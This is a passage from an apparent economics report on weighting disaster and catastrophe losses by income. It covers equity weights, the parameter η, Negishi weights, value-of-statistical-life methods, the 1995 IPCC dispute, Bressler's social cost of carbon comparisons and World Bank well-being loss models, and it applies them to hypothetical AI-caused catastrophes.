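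The ratio of a weighted total to an unweighted one is the average weight, with each victim counted in proportion to their dollar loss. At η = 1.4, the average weight would be 8 if all the damage fell on people with about 23% of the median American income. The corresponding income is about 25% of the median for the 4-fold increase at η = 1, and 20% for the 25-fold increase at η = 2. The eightfold figure therefore reflects where GIVE places climate damage, and it can't be carried over to AI. If all of an AI catastrophe's losses fell on people with the median American income, the same formula would leave the total unchanged.

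Prest and colleagues note that earlier studies and Germany's official estimate showed a similar proportional increase. This agreement is weaker support than it seems, because Anthoff co-wrote their paper and all four earlier studies they cite, and extended the GIVE model for the German manual.

The other limitation is that using one weight per country hides inequality within it. If half of a country's people live on $2,000 and half on $18,000, their average income is $10,000. With a reference income of $10,000, the country gets a weight of one. But at η = 1.4, a loss that took the same number of dollars from everyone should get a weight of about 5. The weight should be 9.5 if only the poorer half lost money and 0.44 if only the richer half did. Prest and colleagues expect that finer data would probably raise their estimate, because the weight rises more and more steeply as income falls.

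Models can account for income differences within countries as well as between them. In *Within-country inequality and the shaping of a just global climate policy*, Young-Brun, Dennig and colleagues (2025) built a climate model that divides each of 179 countries into ten income groups, with inequality aversion set at 1.5. A model of AI losses could use the same income data, but it would also need evidence on which income groups an AI catastrophe would hit.

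### Risk, time and inequality

As η rises from zero, weighted estimates of the SCC first fall and then rise, which gives a U-shaped curve. This happens because a climate model uses the same η to weight losses to poor people against losses to rich people, losses to future people against losses to people today, and losses in bad economic outcomes against losses in good ones.

The model multiplies each dollar of damage by (y*/y)^η, where y* is today's reference income and y is the victim's income at the time of the damage in the simulated future. A descendant with twice the reference income has a weight of 1 at η = 0, 0.5 at η = 1 and 0.25 at η = 2. For a victim with a fifth of the reference income, the weights are 1, 5 and 25. Much climate damage falls on future people whom economists expect to be richer, so raising η a little mainly shrinks those losses. As η rises further, the weights on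 the poorest victims grow without limit, and their losses eventually dominate the total.

Economists usually express the effect on future losses through the discount rate. In a formula that goes back to Frank Ramsey in 1928,

r = ρ + η × g

where r is the annual discount rate on money, ρ is the discount on future well-being just for being later, and g is the growth rate of consumption per person. If consumption grows by 1.5% a year, raising η from 0 to 1 adds 1.5 percentage points to the discount rate, which cuts the present value of a loss a century from now by more than three-quarters.

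The falling part of the curve should matter much less for AI catastrophes. A catastrophe model usually estimates losses over the next year, when incomes will be close to today's. Raising η would then increase the weight of victims below the reference income and reduce the weight of those above it, and discounting would do little to offset the increase.

Most climate studies apply η across time but not across people alive at the same time. Zito Guerriero and colleagues explain that modellers typically average consumption across the world in each year before calculating utility, which amounts to setting η at zero within each year. This is hard to defend, because a loss to an American in 2100 counts for less on the grounds that they will probably be richer than people are now, while a loss to a farmer in Niger today counts no more than the same loss to an American today.

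Although using a single η would be consistent, there is a good case for separate numbers, because how cautious people are with their own money differs from how much they mind others being poor. In 2019, Anthoff and Johannes Emmerling proposed a way to separate the two. Their method first uses a parameter for inequality to find, for each year, the level of consumption that would be as good as the actual unequal distribution if everyone had it. It then compares the years using a second parameter. In their central estimate, weighting raised the SCC about 2.5-fold from an American perspective, much less than in studies that used one parameter for both.

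Separate parameters for aversion to risk and aversion to inequality would also suit catastrophe models. The average annual loss treats a 1% chance of losing $100 billion as equal to a certain loss of $1 billion. An analyst might accept that and still want to give more weight to poor people's losses, or might want extra caution about huge losses without weighting by income. A single η allows neither, because it sets both aversions at once.

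The UK Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance* sets η at 1.0 for discounting over time, whereas the Treasury uses 1.3 for weighting between people. Freeman and Groom (2026), in *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, an independent review that the Treasury commissioned, recommended 1.25 for both. They agree that the two uses of η involve different concepts, but defend a common value as a convention that would keep the rules simple.

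### How economists estimate η

One method looks at income taxes. Suppose a government sets its taxes so that everyone gives up the same amount of utility. Then η follows from two tax rates:

η = ln(1 − marginal rate) / ln(1 − average rate)

If a taxpayer pays 21% of their income overall and 30% on the last pound, the implied η is about 1.5. If the two rates were equal, as under a flat tax, η would be 1. These estimates rely on the questionable assumption that governments aim for equal sacrifice. Freeman and Groom point out that actual tax schedules also reflect lobbying, the need for revenue and the worry that people will work less.

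Other methods use private behaviour. If households barely change their spending plans when interest rates move, η is high, because they strongly prefer a steady income. People who insure a large share of their wealth also reveal a high η. Economists also use life-satisfaction surveys to estimate how quickly the benefit of extra income fades. Freeman and Groom collected the main British estimates, along with surveys of experts.

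| Evidence | Estimate of η |
|---|---|
| British income taxes | 1.5 to 1.6 |
| Household consumption and interest rates | 1.6 |
| Demand for insurance | 2.2 |
| Reported life satisfaction | 1.3 |
| Survey of experts on discounting | mean 1.35, median 1 |
| Survey of philosophers | median 1.25 |

A pooled estimate from the British behavioural and survey data is about 1.5, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.44 to 1.61. The interval understates the uncertainty because it is based on the assumption that all the methods measure the same thing. Freeman and Groom chose a lower number partly because some of the evidence concerns private attitudes to risk, which they think should count for less in social decisions.

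A value of η can also be tested by the transfers it would justify. When money is taken from one person and given to someone half as rich, some of it may be lost along the way. At η = 1, the transfer is worthwhile as long as no more than 50% is lost. The limit rises to 58% at η = 1.25 and 75% at η = 2. The results are more startling between countries, where one person may be ten times richer than the other. Even at η = 1, a transfer between them would be worthwhile if almost 90% of the money were lost. Some people will take that as a reason to reject the weights, and others as a reason to give more to the poor.

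Estimates of η based on foreign aid can be below 1, so a modeller who used them would give poor countries much smaller weights than one who took η from domestic taxes. But a small aid budget mostly reflects how little a government is willing to give to foreigners, and is almost no evidence of how much a dollar would help them. If the weight is supposed to measure the effect on the victim, life-satisfaction data are more relevant, although they depend on people in different circumstances using the answer scale in the same way.

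The disagreement over η matters most when incomes are far apart. Raising η from 1.25 to 1.5 increases the weight from 2.4 to 2.8 for a household on half the reference income, but from about 130 to about 350 for a person on a fiftieth of the reference income. A global model of AI losses would include many people that poor, so it would be a mistake to use one value of η and report the total to three significant figures.

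### Weights that cancel out income

Some climate models do contain weights, but ones that work in the opposite direction. They take their name from the economist Takashi Negishi, who proved in 1960 that the outcome of a competitive market is the same as the outcome of maximising a weighted sum of people's utilities, if the weights are chosen correctly. The correct weight for each person is inversely proportional to the utility of an extra dollar to them. With the utility function used above, that weight is y^η, so the value of one more dollar to a person becomes

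y^η × y^(−η) = 1

To make a dollar count the same for everyone again, the model has to give rich people's utility more weight. At η = 1.4, the utility of a person on $60,000 gets 25 times the weight of the utility of a person on $6,000.

*Optimal Carbon Prices in an Unequal World* (Lang, 2025) lists several well-known climate models that use Negishi weights, including RICE, which the economist William Nordhaus helped develop. Modellers have practical reasons for using them. A model that maximised unweighted total utility would transfer huge sums from rich regions to poor ones, which modellers considered politically unrealistic. With Negishi weights, such transfers no longer increase the total being maximised. The weights also produce a single worldwide carbon price, which cuts emissions at the lowest cost in dollars.

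The main objection is ethical. Elizabeth Stanton and colleagues complained in 2009 that such models act "as if human welfare is more valuable in the richer parts of the world". Stanton also pointed out that the models apply diminishing marginal utility when comparing generations but suppress it when comparing countries. A more technical criticism is that adjusting the weights in every period distorts how much each region saves.

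A modeller who only wants to predict what markets would do can fairly defend the weights as a way to simulate markets, with no claim about whose welfare matters. But using the same model to recommend a carbon price requires an ethical justification, which this defence doesn't provide. Lang addresses the worry about unrealistic transfers more simply, by forbidding transfers between regions in the model and giving everyone's utility equal weight.

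When Lang made that change in RICE, the best uniform carbon price for 2025 rose by about 15%. When each region could have its own price, total emissions were 21% lower than in the Negishi version. Both effects are modest compared with an eightfold rise in the SCC. The two studies use different models, but much of the difference comes from what they weight. Prest and colleagues weighted worldwide damage to compare it with costs to Americans. Lang looked for the best worldwide policy, in which poor countries also pay to cut emissions, so their costs get high weights too.

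Weighting could even lower the best uniform price. Lang shows that it raises the price only if poorer countries prefer a higher price than richer countries do. Poorer countries did prefer a higher price in the simulations, mainly because of Africa, which faces the greatest damage and the fastest population growth. Africa's preferred price was more than twice that of the United States.

Something similar could happen with AI. If AI companies' shareholders pay for a safeguard that prevents a catastrophe that would mostly hurt poor countries, weighting greatly strengthens the case for the safeguard. But if the safeguard also delays cheap medical advice or tutoring in those countries, the losses from the delay should get the same high weights, and the case for the safeguard could become weaker than it would be without weighting.

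### Why fewer studies use equity weights

Equity weights used to be common in climate economics. Zito Guerriero and colleagues found them in almost 40% of the studies from 2000 to 2005 that made original estimates of the social cost of carbon (SCC), compared with under 5% from 2020 to 2025. The US government's change of policy can't explain this decline, because the government first adopted a weighting formula of this kind in 2023 and withdrew it only at the end of the period.

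Authors who leave weights out commonly appeal to the Kaldor–Hicks test, but economists have known about it and its problems since the 1940s, so it can't be the whole reason for the decline in weighting after 2005. Convenience probably matters more. A model that tracks only average world consumption has no income differences to weight. Official American estimates were also unweighted, which gave researchers who wanted to influence them or compare results with them a reason to leave weights out.

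The long argument over discount rates may also have drawn attention away from equity weights. That argument began in earnest after Nicholas Stern's 2006 review for the British government and Nordhaus's reply reached very different conclusions about how quickly to cut emissions, mostly because they used different discount rates. Yet researchers now test fewer discount rates too. About 60% of studies in the 2000s reported results for more than one rate, while more than half of those from 2015 to 2025 used a single rate. Economists may have become less inclined to show how their results depend on ethical choices in general. None of these explanations involves economists finding that the weights were wrong.

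## Valuing deaths in rich and poor countries

An equity weight multiplies a sum of money, so a modeller who wants to weight deaths must first give them a monetary value, usually the value of a statistical life (VSL). The VSL is higher in rich countries than in poor ones. Economists have debated this difference for three decades, mostly in work on climate change.

### The row over the 1995 climate report

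In the mid-1990s the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that reviews climate research for governments, had a team of economists assess the social costs of warming. The journalist Fred Pearce reported in *Global row over value of human life* (1995) that they valued a life at $1.5 million in the richest countries and $100,000 in poorer ones. Bressler and Heal's *Valuing Excess Deaths Caused by Climate Change* (2022) describes the gap between developed and developing countries in the draft assessment as tenfold.

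India's environment minister, Kamal Nath, wrote to ministers around the world that the calculations were "absurd and discriminatory". At a meeting in Geneva in July 1995, delegates from India, China, Brazil, Cuba and other countries vetoed a summary of the chapter. They wanted the same value for everybody and preferred the higher one. The Independent (1995) quoted a critic who thought the economists seemed to endorse "the economics of genocide".

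One member of the team, David Pearce of University College London, refused to revise the work. He said that a common value might be legitimate but wasn't what the IPCC had asked for, that averaging the values would barely change the conclusions, and that there was no scientific basis for using the highest value everywhere. He also told Times Higher Education that assessing everyone equally would mean "allocating all our national income to life-saving". That worry is fair when a poor country spends its own money as if its citizens had American incomes, but it is weaker when a rich country is deciding how far to cut its own emissions, because the poor aren't paying for the cuts.

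Aubrey Meyer, a campaigner at the Global Commons Institute in London, said the work put the damage from a doubling of carbon dioxide at 1.5% to 2% of world output, and the cost of preventing it at more than 2%. The gap was so small that a higher value for deaths in poor countries might have pushed the damage above the cost of prevention. David Pearce denied that the chapter was an argument for doing nothing.

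Governments eventually amended the summary, but the chapter stayed unchanged. The IPCC's next report, in 2001, discussed applying one average value to all countries, and its *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) stated that the panel had recommended uniform values. The disputed chapter had already noted that deaths in every country would count about equally if analysts gave money a weight inversely related to income. But the team left that weighting to others, and many readers took the unweighted figures to mean what people were worth.

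### Why the VSL rises with income

Bressler and Heal estimate that an average American would pay about $1,100 to lower their risk of death by 1 in 10,000, which makes the VSL $11 million. Someone who lives on $2,000 a year would have to give up more than half their income to pay that, however much they wanted to live. Because few researchers have measured the VSL in poor countries, analysts usually extrapolate from richer ones:

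VSL(y) = VSL(y*) × (y / y*)^ε

Here y is the victims' income, y* is the income at which the VSL is known, and ε (epsilon) is the percentage by which the VSL rises when income rises by 1%. If the victims' income is a tenth of y*, their VSL is a tenth of the known value at ε = 1 and about a thirtieth at ε = 1.5.

The main argument for using these values is that they respect people's own choices. *Valuing Mortality Risk Reductions in Global Benefit-Cost Analysis* (Robinson, Hammitt and O'Keeffe, 2019) describes this respect as the basis of conventional benefit-cost analysis. Bressler and Heal set out the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's version of the argument, that if people would pay at most $50 to remove a 1 in 100,000 risk of death, the government shouldn't make them pay $70. A car safety rule might pass a test that uses the national average VSL and still force poor buyers to spend money on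 safety that they would rather spend on food or medical care.

This works only if the people protected also pay, as Sunstein accepts. Bressler and Heal imagine a factory that pollutes a poor neighbourhood and brings it no benefits. The residents' VSL is $5 million and the national average is $11 million. Valuing their deaths at the average might stop the factory, which would protect the residents at no cost to them and without overriding any choice of theirs. If the smoke also reached a rich neighbourhood with a VSL of $30 million, an analyst who used each group's own VSL would give one death there the same weight as six in the poor neighbourhood.

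Viscusi and Schoonover, in *Equitable Assignment of Standing for Intergenerational and International Environmental Policies*, defend country-specific values even for climate change, where most of the victims wouldn't be paying for American regulations. They argue that a benefit should be measured by the preferences of the people who receive it, and that people in a poor country would value a reduction in risk according to their own resources. The amount Americans would pay to protect foreigners measures American altruism rather than the benefit to those foreigners. They also want rich countries to subsidise poorer ones that would otherwise gain too little from cutting emissions.

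Viscusi and Schoonover start with an American VSL of $12 million for everyone and then make the VSL proportional to income. This change lowers the benefit of preventing climate deaths by 20% in the richest quarter of countries and by 98% in the poorest. They also present a projection of more than 160,000 extra deaths in the poorest quarter by 2050 and about 25,000 in the richest. Together, these figures imply that the richest quarter would have about a tenth of the deaths but about two-thirds of their total monetary value. Each country's VSL may be a good guide to how that country should spend its own money, but that doesn't mean an American agency should add up losses valued this way to decide how much harm American emissions do.

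### Broome's objection

In its 2023 estimate of the social cost of carbon, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) added up different countries' values for reducing the risk of death. The EPA wrote that the figures showed only what residents would pay and didn't reflect the value of reducing risks in different places. The philosopher John Broome objected that the agency was using these values to find the policy with the best results, and was therefore counting one Swiss death about the same as 20 Bangladeshi deaths.

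Economists often say that the VSL is a price for small risks, not for lives. Broome thinks this makes no difference, because a risk of death is bad only because death is bad. Suppose one threat will kill one of a town's 10,000 residents at random, and another will kill a particular resident, who is much like the others. The town loses one person either way, so averting either threat does the same amount of good. Broome allows that it may be fairer to spread a risk than to concentrate it, but he treats fairness as a separate matter.

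The EPA appealed to the Kaldor–Hicks test, which economists have criticized since the 1940s. Bressler and Heal add that the government doesn't follow the test domestically, since US agencies use one VSL for all Americans regardless of income. The climate estimates don't follow it strictly either. They measure incomes at purchasing power parity, which adjusts for lower prices in poor countries. Winners would have to compensate losers at market exchange rates, so they might not be able to do so even if the total in adjusted dollars is positive.

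Broome would treat a year of life in good health as equally good for everyone. An analyst would estimate what people in each country would pay for such a year and choose weights that make the weighted amounts equal. Each country's weight would also apply to everything else there, including crops and houses. Broome admits that a healthy year may be better for a rich person, but average happiness rises far less than in proportion to income.

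Marc Fleurbaey and James Hammitt object that counting years of life is unfair to people with a low life expectancy. Broome thinks the unfairness lies in their situation and calls for redistribution, not a different valuation. Life expectancy often differs only modestly between countries. Switzerland has about 20 times Bangladesh's income per person, but its life expectancy is only about 15% longer. Age could matter much more in an AI-assisted epidemic, because one that mainly killed old people would take far fewer years of life per death than one that mainly killed children.

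### One value for everyone

A simpler solution is to use the average VSL of the whole population for every death, as the United States and Britain do within their borders. For deaths worldwide, the choice of population makes a big difference. The OECD's *Mortality Risk Valuation in Policy Assessment* (2025) recommends a starting VSL of $8.5 million for the United States and $2.7 million for the world. Viscusi and Schoonover knew of no government agency that had applied the American value worldwide.

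An analyst who equalises only the value of deaths can end up ignoring what poor people want. Suppose the residents of a poor country have a VSL of $0.3 million and the analyst uses $2.7 million. A project that prevents one death then ranks above one that adds $2 million to their harvest, although the residents would much prefer the harvest. If the analyst instead keeps the residents' VSL and multiplies everything by a weight of nine, the death counts as $2.7 million and the harvest as $18 million, so the harvest ranks above preventing the death. For this reason, Broome prefers to weight all losses, as do Bressler and Heal, who still consider a uniform VSL better than no adjustment.

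By default, the OECD scales the VSL in proportion to national income. It allows for a single value in some cases, such as common policies in the European Union, and mentions air pollution and climate change as other possibilities. It leaves equity weights out because there is no agreement on whether or how to use them.

Pega, Momen and colleagues (2026), from the World Health Organization (WHO) and several universities, also scale by income in *Valuing reductions in the risk of death in benefit–cost analyses*. They started with the American VSL, which is 156 times American income per person, and extrapolated it to 182 countries in international dollars, which adjust for local prices. They repeated the calculation with a higher ε for poorer countries.

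| Country group | VSL at ε = 1 ($ million) | VSL with higher ε for poorer countries ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Low income | 0.36 | 0.06 |
| Lower-middle income | 1.55 | 1.02 |
| Upper-middle income | 3.82 | 2.99 |
| High income | 10.29 | 10.29 |

The ratio between the top and bottom rows is 29 in one column and about 170 in the other. There is little evidence for choosing between the two columns. Pega and colleagues count only 17 VSL studies from low-income and lower-middle-income countries, with about 22,000 participants. Their estimates are interim, and they say nobody should cite them as the WHO's recommended method. They also tell analysts to examine separately how benefits and costs fall on richer and poorer people.

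### Combining income-based values with equity weights

An analyst who scales the VSL by income and then applies equity weights is making two adjustments that work against each other. Scaling multiplies the value of a death by (y/y*)^ε, and weighting multiplies it by (y/y*)^(−η), so

weighted value of a death = VSL(y*) × (y / y*)^(ε−η)

If a person with an income of $60,000 has a VSL of $10 million, then at ε = 1 a person with an income of $6,000 has a VSL of $1 million. With $60,000 as the reference income and η = 1, the poorer person's weight is 10, which raises the value of their death to $10 million, the same as the richer person's. At η = 1.4 the weight is about 25, so their death counts as about $25 million, two and a half times as much as the richer person's. The table gives the value of the poorer person's death as a multiple of the richer person's for other values of ε and η.

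| | No weights (η = 0) | η = 1 | η = 1.4 | η = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε = 1 | 0.10 | 1 | 2.5 | 10 |
| ε = 1.5 | 0.03 | 0.32 | 0.79 | 3.2 |

When ε equals η, equity weighting values every death at the VSL of someone with the reference income. This is the American VSL if the reference is American income, or the VSL at average world income if the reference is the world average. If the analyst also weights all other losses, the choice of reference changes only the units, but if other losses stay unweighted, the higher American VSL makes deaths count for more relative to property.

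The multiple of 2.5 is hard to defend. When weights convert money into well-being, a death's weighted value measures how much well-being the victim loses, so the multiple implies that being alive is worth 2.5 times as much to the poorer person. Few people believe that. The most likely explanation is that ε and η come from separate studies that are not quite consistent with each other. The OECD notes that Robinson and colleagues recommend ε = 1.5 when extrapolating to poorer countries, and with that value the multiple drops to 0.79. A modeller who thinks all deaths should count equally would do better to set ε equal to η than to accept a multiple derived from two uncertain numbers. Someone who wants poor people's deaths to count for more could argue for that directly.

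### Four prices for the same harm

*Breaking Down the Mortality and Social Cost of Carbon* (Bressler, 2025) tests how much these choices affect the SCC. It combines a climate and economic model with estimates of deaths from heat and cold in 184 countries, and runs the combined model 10,000 times to allow for uncertainty. On average, every 7,309 tonnes of carbon dioxide emitted in 2025, about the lifetime emissions of 5.7 Americans, cause one death by 2300. That assumes people become less vulnerable to heat as they get richer. If they don't, every 2,542 tonnes cause one death.

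Of these deaths, 83% occur in low-income and lower-middle-income countries, and only 2% in Europe. Niger has nearly twice as many as Europe, yet the EPA's method values an average European death the same as 29 deaths in Niger. Bressler then priced the same physical damage in four ways, with η at 1.4 and ε at 1. The last column shows the estimates when the weighting uses average world income as its reference instead of average American income.

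| Method | Deaths ($ per tonne) | Other damage | SCC | SCC with world-average reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VSL proportional to income (the EPA's method) | 145 | 92 | 237 | 237 |
| World-average VSL for every death | 287 | 93 | 380 | 380 |
| Equity weights on all damage | 2,723 | 844 | 3,567 | 574 |
| Extra weight on the well-being of the worse off | 10,880 | 959 | 11,839 | 2,095 |

The final row uses a form of prioritarianism, which gives a loss of well-being more weight if it falls on someone worse off. The uncertainty within each row is also large. For example, the EPA-style estimate of $237 has a 95% range from −$93 to $861.

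Using a world-average VSL nearly doubles the total value of the deaths compared with the EPA's method, so David Pearce's claim that averaging would change little does not hold in this model. It would hold if each country's deaths were proportional to its population, because the overvaluation of some deaths would then cancel out the undervaluation of others.

The highest SCC is 50 times the lowest. For comparison, when Bressler applied different discounting assumptions to the EPA's method, Stern's gave an SCC of $317 and Nordhaus's from 2007 gave $72, a factor of about 4. With Nordhaus's 2023 assumptions, the factor falls to about 3. Bressler concludes that how to value lives is now the most consequential choice in estimating the SCC.

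That conclusion holds for an American agency deciding how much Americans should pay to avoid a tonne of emissions, because it needs all four estimates in American-income dollars. But part of the factor of 50 comes from switching to those dollars. With average world income as the reference, which Bressler considers more directly comparable with the two unweighted methods, the highest estimate is about 9 times the lowest. Without the prioritarian estimate, the factor is 2.4, less than the effect of discounting. So for anyone who doesn't accept prioritarianism, the method of valuing lives matters more than discounting mainly when rich people are paying to protect poor ones.

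### Deaths in an AI catastrophe

The formula with ε − η applies to any cause of death, unlike Bressler's factor of 50, which depends on heat killing people mostly in poor countries. If an AI-assisted epidemic killed one million people, the VSLs from Pega and colleagues at ε = 1 and their world average of $3.76 million would give the following totals.

| Where the million people die | VSL proportional to income ($ trillion) | World-average VSL ($ trillion) |
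|---|---|---|
| Everywhere, in proportion to population | 3.76 | 3.76 |
| Only in low-income countries | 0.36 | 3.76 |
| Only in high-income countries | 10.29 | 3.76 |

Switching to a uniform VSL would not change the total if the epidemic killed the same share of people in every country, or if a catastrophe killed everyone. A uniform VSL raises the total about tenfold if all the victims live in low-income countries, and cuts it by nearly two-thirds if they all live in high-income ones. Equity weights with η = 1 and average world income as the reference would give the same totals as the uniform VSL. At η = 1.4, the total for low-income countries would be about $9.6 trillion. Discounting would barely change any of these totals, since a catastrophe model usually covers a single year.

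The argument from people's own choices applies when those at risk also pay for protection. If a poor country's government is deciding how much of its health budget to spend on preparing for an AI-assisted epidemic, its citizens' VSL is a sensible guide, because using an American VSL could divert money from things they need more. But if an AI company in California is deciding whether to pay for a safeguard, and many of the people at risk live in Bangladesh, those people lose nothing when the analyst gives their deaths a higher value. Bressler and Heal expect the way governments value climate deaths to set a precedent for other global risks, and give the example of safety rules for the most secure biological laboratories, where an accident could start a pandemic. Rules on AI systems that could help someone make a pathogen would raise nearly the same question.

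Large risks cause a further problem, because the VSL is based on what people would pay to avoid small ones. On the figures Pega and colleagues use, a person would pay about 1.6% of a year's income to avoid a 1 in 10,000 risk of death. Multiplying by 100 gives more than a year and a half's income to avoid a 1 in 100 risk, which most people couldn't afford. An AI catastrophe that has a 1% chance of happening in a given year and would kill 1% of the population exposes each person to a 1 in 10,000 risk. But if it would kill everyone, the risk per person would be 1 in 100, and multiplying deaths by an ordinary VSL would no longer reliably estimate what people would pay to avoid it.

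## Modelling how losses reduce people's well-being

Like the VSL, equity weights become unreliable when losses are large, and they ignore savings, insurance and government aid. World Bank economists have developed another method since 2016. They simulate how a disaster affects households at different income levels, estimate how much utility each household loses, and convert the total back into money. The result, called the well-being loss, is the uniform fall in national consumption that would reduce total utility as much as the disaster does.

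*Unbreakable* (Hallegatte, Vogt-Schilb and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the case for modelling well-being with two flood defences that cost about the same. One protects a rich district of a capital city and prevents $10 million of damage a year. The other protects poor districts of a smaller city and prevents $5 million. Comparing only the damage prevented always favours the first, even if the second does more for people's lives. It also gives a government no reason to pay for emergency aid or better access to savings accounts, because these prevent no damage.

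### From damaged assets to lost utility

Floods in Mumbai in July 2005 affected 4.2 million people and caused 35 billion rupees of damage. Hallegatte, Bangalore and Vogt-Schilb (2016), in *Assessing Socioeconomic Resilience to Floods in 90 Countries*, used them as a test case. Their calculation has seven steps:

1. **Damage.** The modellers divide the damage between poor and non-poor households. Poor households in Mumbai were 71% more likely than the average household to be flooded, and those that were flooded lost about 60% more relative to their wealth.
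2. **Income.** Earnings from work fall in proportion to the assets a household loses, so a herder who loses a third of the herd loses about a third of the income from it. Pensions and other transfers fall only in proportion to national losses, which were tiny in this case.
3. **Savings and support.** Savings, insurance, money from relatives and government aid replace some of the lost income. Few people in Mumbai had insurance, and government aid came to about 10% of the damage.
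4. **Recovery.** Households earn less and pay for repairs until they have rebuilt, which took about 18 months.
5. **Consumption.** The modellers add up the lost income and repair costs that households had to absorb. At the time of the floods, the loss was about 11% for affected poor households and 8% for the others.
6. **Utility.** A utility function with η = 1.5 gives more weight to consumption lost by poor households.
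7. **Conversion.** The modellers find the shared fall in consumption that would have done the same total harm.

The speed of recovery matters because a damaged asset produces no income until someone repairs it. Before aid and savings, the formula for total lost consumption is

consumption loss = damage × (μ + 3/N) / (r + 3/N)

μ is the yearly income from a dollar of assets, r is the discount rate, and N is the number of years until households have repaired 95% of the damage. The unrepaired damage shrinks at a rate of 3/N a year, which leaves e^(−3), or about 5%, after N years. For each dollar still unrepaired, a household loses μ in income and spends 3/N on repairs per year. With μ = 0.3 and r = 6%, a dollar of damage costs $1.12 of discounted consumption if repairs take 18 months and $1.67 if they take ten years.

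For Mumbai, the modellers estimated 39 billion rupees of lost consumption and a well-being loss of about 60 billion rupees, 1.7 times the damage. They calculated that rebuilding in two-thirds of the time would have cut the well-being loss by 3.6% without changing the damage.

Surveys after the floods found income losses similar to those in the model. This is a weak check, because the modellers took their figures for poor households' exposure and damage from the same survey research. Income data also doesn't test the last two steps, which depend on the choice of η.

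### A country with two households

To see how the steps fit together, suppose a flood damages the property of the only two households in a country. The richer household has enough savings to spread its costs over two years, while the poorer one has no savings and must bear all of its costs in the first year. At η = 1.5, the utility of consuming y dollars in a year is −2/√y. For simplicity, the example leaves out discounting.

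| | Poorer household | Richer household |
|---|---|---|
| Normal yearly consumption | $10,000 | $40,000 |
| Damage | $3,000 | $7,000 |
| Income lost during repairs | $600 | $800 |
| Fall in consumption | $3,600 for one year | $3,900 a year for two years |
| Normal yearly utility | −0.0200 | −0.0100 |
| Yearly utility after the flood | −0.0250 | −0.0105 |
| Total utility lost | 0.0050 | 0.0011 |

The poorer household bears 30% of the damage but 83% of the lost utility. Cutting both households' consumption by 30.8% for one year would do the same total harm. That cut is $15,400 of the country's $50,000 consumption, so the well-being loss measured this way is about 1.5 times the $10,000 of damage.

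An equity weight with η = 1.5 would count a dollar lost by the poorer household eight times as much as a dollar lost by the richer one. In the simulation, a dollar of damage harms the poorer household 11 times as much as the richer one, because its consumption falls so far and it has no savings to draw on.

The conversion also depends on how the imaginary fall is shared, so a modeller needs to state this. If a "uniform" fall meant the same number of dollars from each household, rather than the same percentage, the well-being loss would be only about $7,700. Taking an equal sum from the poorer household does so much harm that a smaller total would match the harm from the flood.

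Suppose the government now takes $1,000 from the richer household and gives it to the poorer one. The damage is still $10,000, but the well-being loss drops by $3,300 to about $12,100. Middelanis, Jafino and Kawasoe (2026), in *Coverage or Intensity of Support?*, simulated similar payments in 131 countries. A dollar of flat-rate aid avoided $14 to $18 of well-being losses when it went only to affected households in the poorest fifth, and $5 to $6 when it went to all affected households. These ratios are optimistic because they leave out administrative costs and assume that aid always reaches the right people.

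### Three sets of global results

World Bank economists have published three main sets of global estimates of well-being losses from disasters. *Unbreakable* estimates that floods, windstorms, earthquakes and tsunamis in 117 countries cause $327 billion of damage and $520 billion of well-being losses a year. By its estimates, the poorest 20% of people bear 11% of the damage but 47% of the well-being losses.

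Middelanis, Jafino and colleagues (2025), in *Global Socio-economic Resilience to Natural Disasters*, rebuilt the model for 132 countries. Each dollar of damage reduced well-being as much as a $2 fall in national consumption. The poorest fifth within each country suffered 9% of the damage but 33% of the well-being losses. A dollar of damage caused a 67% greater well-being loss in low-income countries than in high-income ones, and recovery there took 56% longer.

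*Coverage or Intensity of Support?* (March 2026) estimates $589 billion of damage, $758 billion of lost consumption and $1,143 billion of well-being losses a year. Lost consumption is 29% higher than the damage because it includes lost income and the other costs of recovery. Well-being losses are 51% higher than lost consumption because they also account for who loses the consumption and how deep their losses are.

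The modellers changed much of the calculation between the first study and the third, so the higher estimate in the third does not mean that disasters became twice as harmful.

| | 2017 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countries | 117 | 132 | 131 |
| Income groups in each country | 2 | 5 | 10 |
| Most frequent events included | About once in 2 years | Once in 10 years | About once in 2 years |
| Source of damage estimates | UN risk assessment from 2015 | Infrastructure risk model from 2023 | Infrastructure risk model from 2023 |
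| Well-being loss per $1 of damage | $1.60 | $2.00 | $1.94 |

The 2026 totals are also in dollars adjusted for local prices, which makes losses in poor countries larger than at market exchange rates. The number of income groups may help explain why the poorest fifth's share of well-being losses fell from 47% to 33%. A model with only two groups probably understates the losses of people just above the bottom fifth, because it treats them like everyone richer.

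Estimates of the ratio of well-being losses to damage have been fairly stable worldwide, but not for individual countries. *Unbreakable* estimated about $1.30 of well-being loss per dollar of damage in both Germany and Senegal. The results in the supplement to *Global Socio-economic Resilience to Natural Disasters* imply $1.36 for Germany and $3.70 for Senegal. Guatemala's figure fell from $4 in the first study to about $2.40 in the second. A single country's figure is therefore too uncertain to serve as a precise weight.

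All three studies leave out deaths and injuries. This would omit most of the harm from an AI-assisted epidemic, so a modeller would have to estimate deaths separately and value them using one of the methods described earlier.

### A global total still treats national dollars alike

The well-being loss corrects for inequality within countries but not between them. In a footnote to their 2016 paper on floods, Hallegatte and colleagues write that the measure ignores the fact that losing $2 of national income hurts more in a low-income country than in a high-income one. They add that including this effect would be straightforward, but that their analysis didn't require comparisons between countries.

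That was reasonable for helping each government choose its own policies, but it becomes a problem when someone adds up losses across countries. *Unbreakable* warns that $130 is more than 40 days of average income in Senegal and little more than one day's in Germany. Yet $130 from either country adds the same amount to the worldwide total of $520 billion.

Income per person is about 45 times as high in the United States as in Malawi, but in the model's 2025 results a dollar of damage counts only 1.3 times as much in Malawi. It causes a well-being loss of about $2.40 there and $1.80 in the United States. The model therefore leaves out most of the correction that an equity weight would make.

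To get a worldwide measure, an analyst can multiply each country's well-being loss by an equity weight for its average income before adding the losses together. With German income as the reference and η = 1, each dollar of Senegal's $130 loss would count more than 30 times as much as a dollar of Germany's loss. Summing the published figures without these weights still counts a dollar of national consumption the same in every country, as an unweighted total does.

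### Scoring places instead of simulating households

Simulations need a lot of data, so many organisations instead use a vulnerability index, which combines indicators such as poverty, education and housing into one score for each place. The INFORM index from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, for example, gives equal weight to three components: hazard and exposure, vulnerability, and lack of coping capacity.

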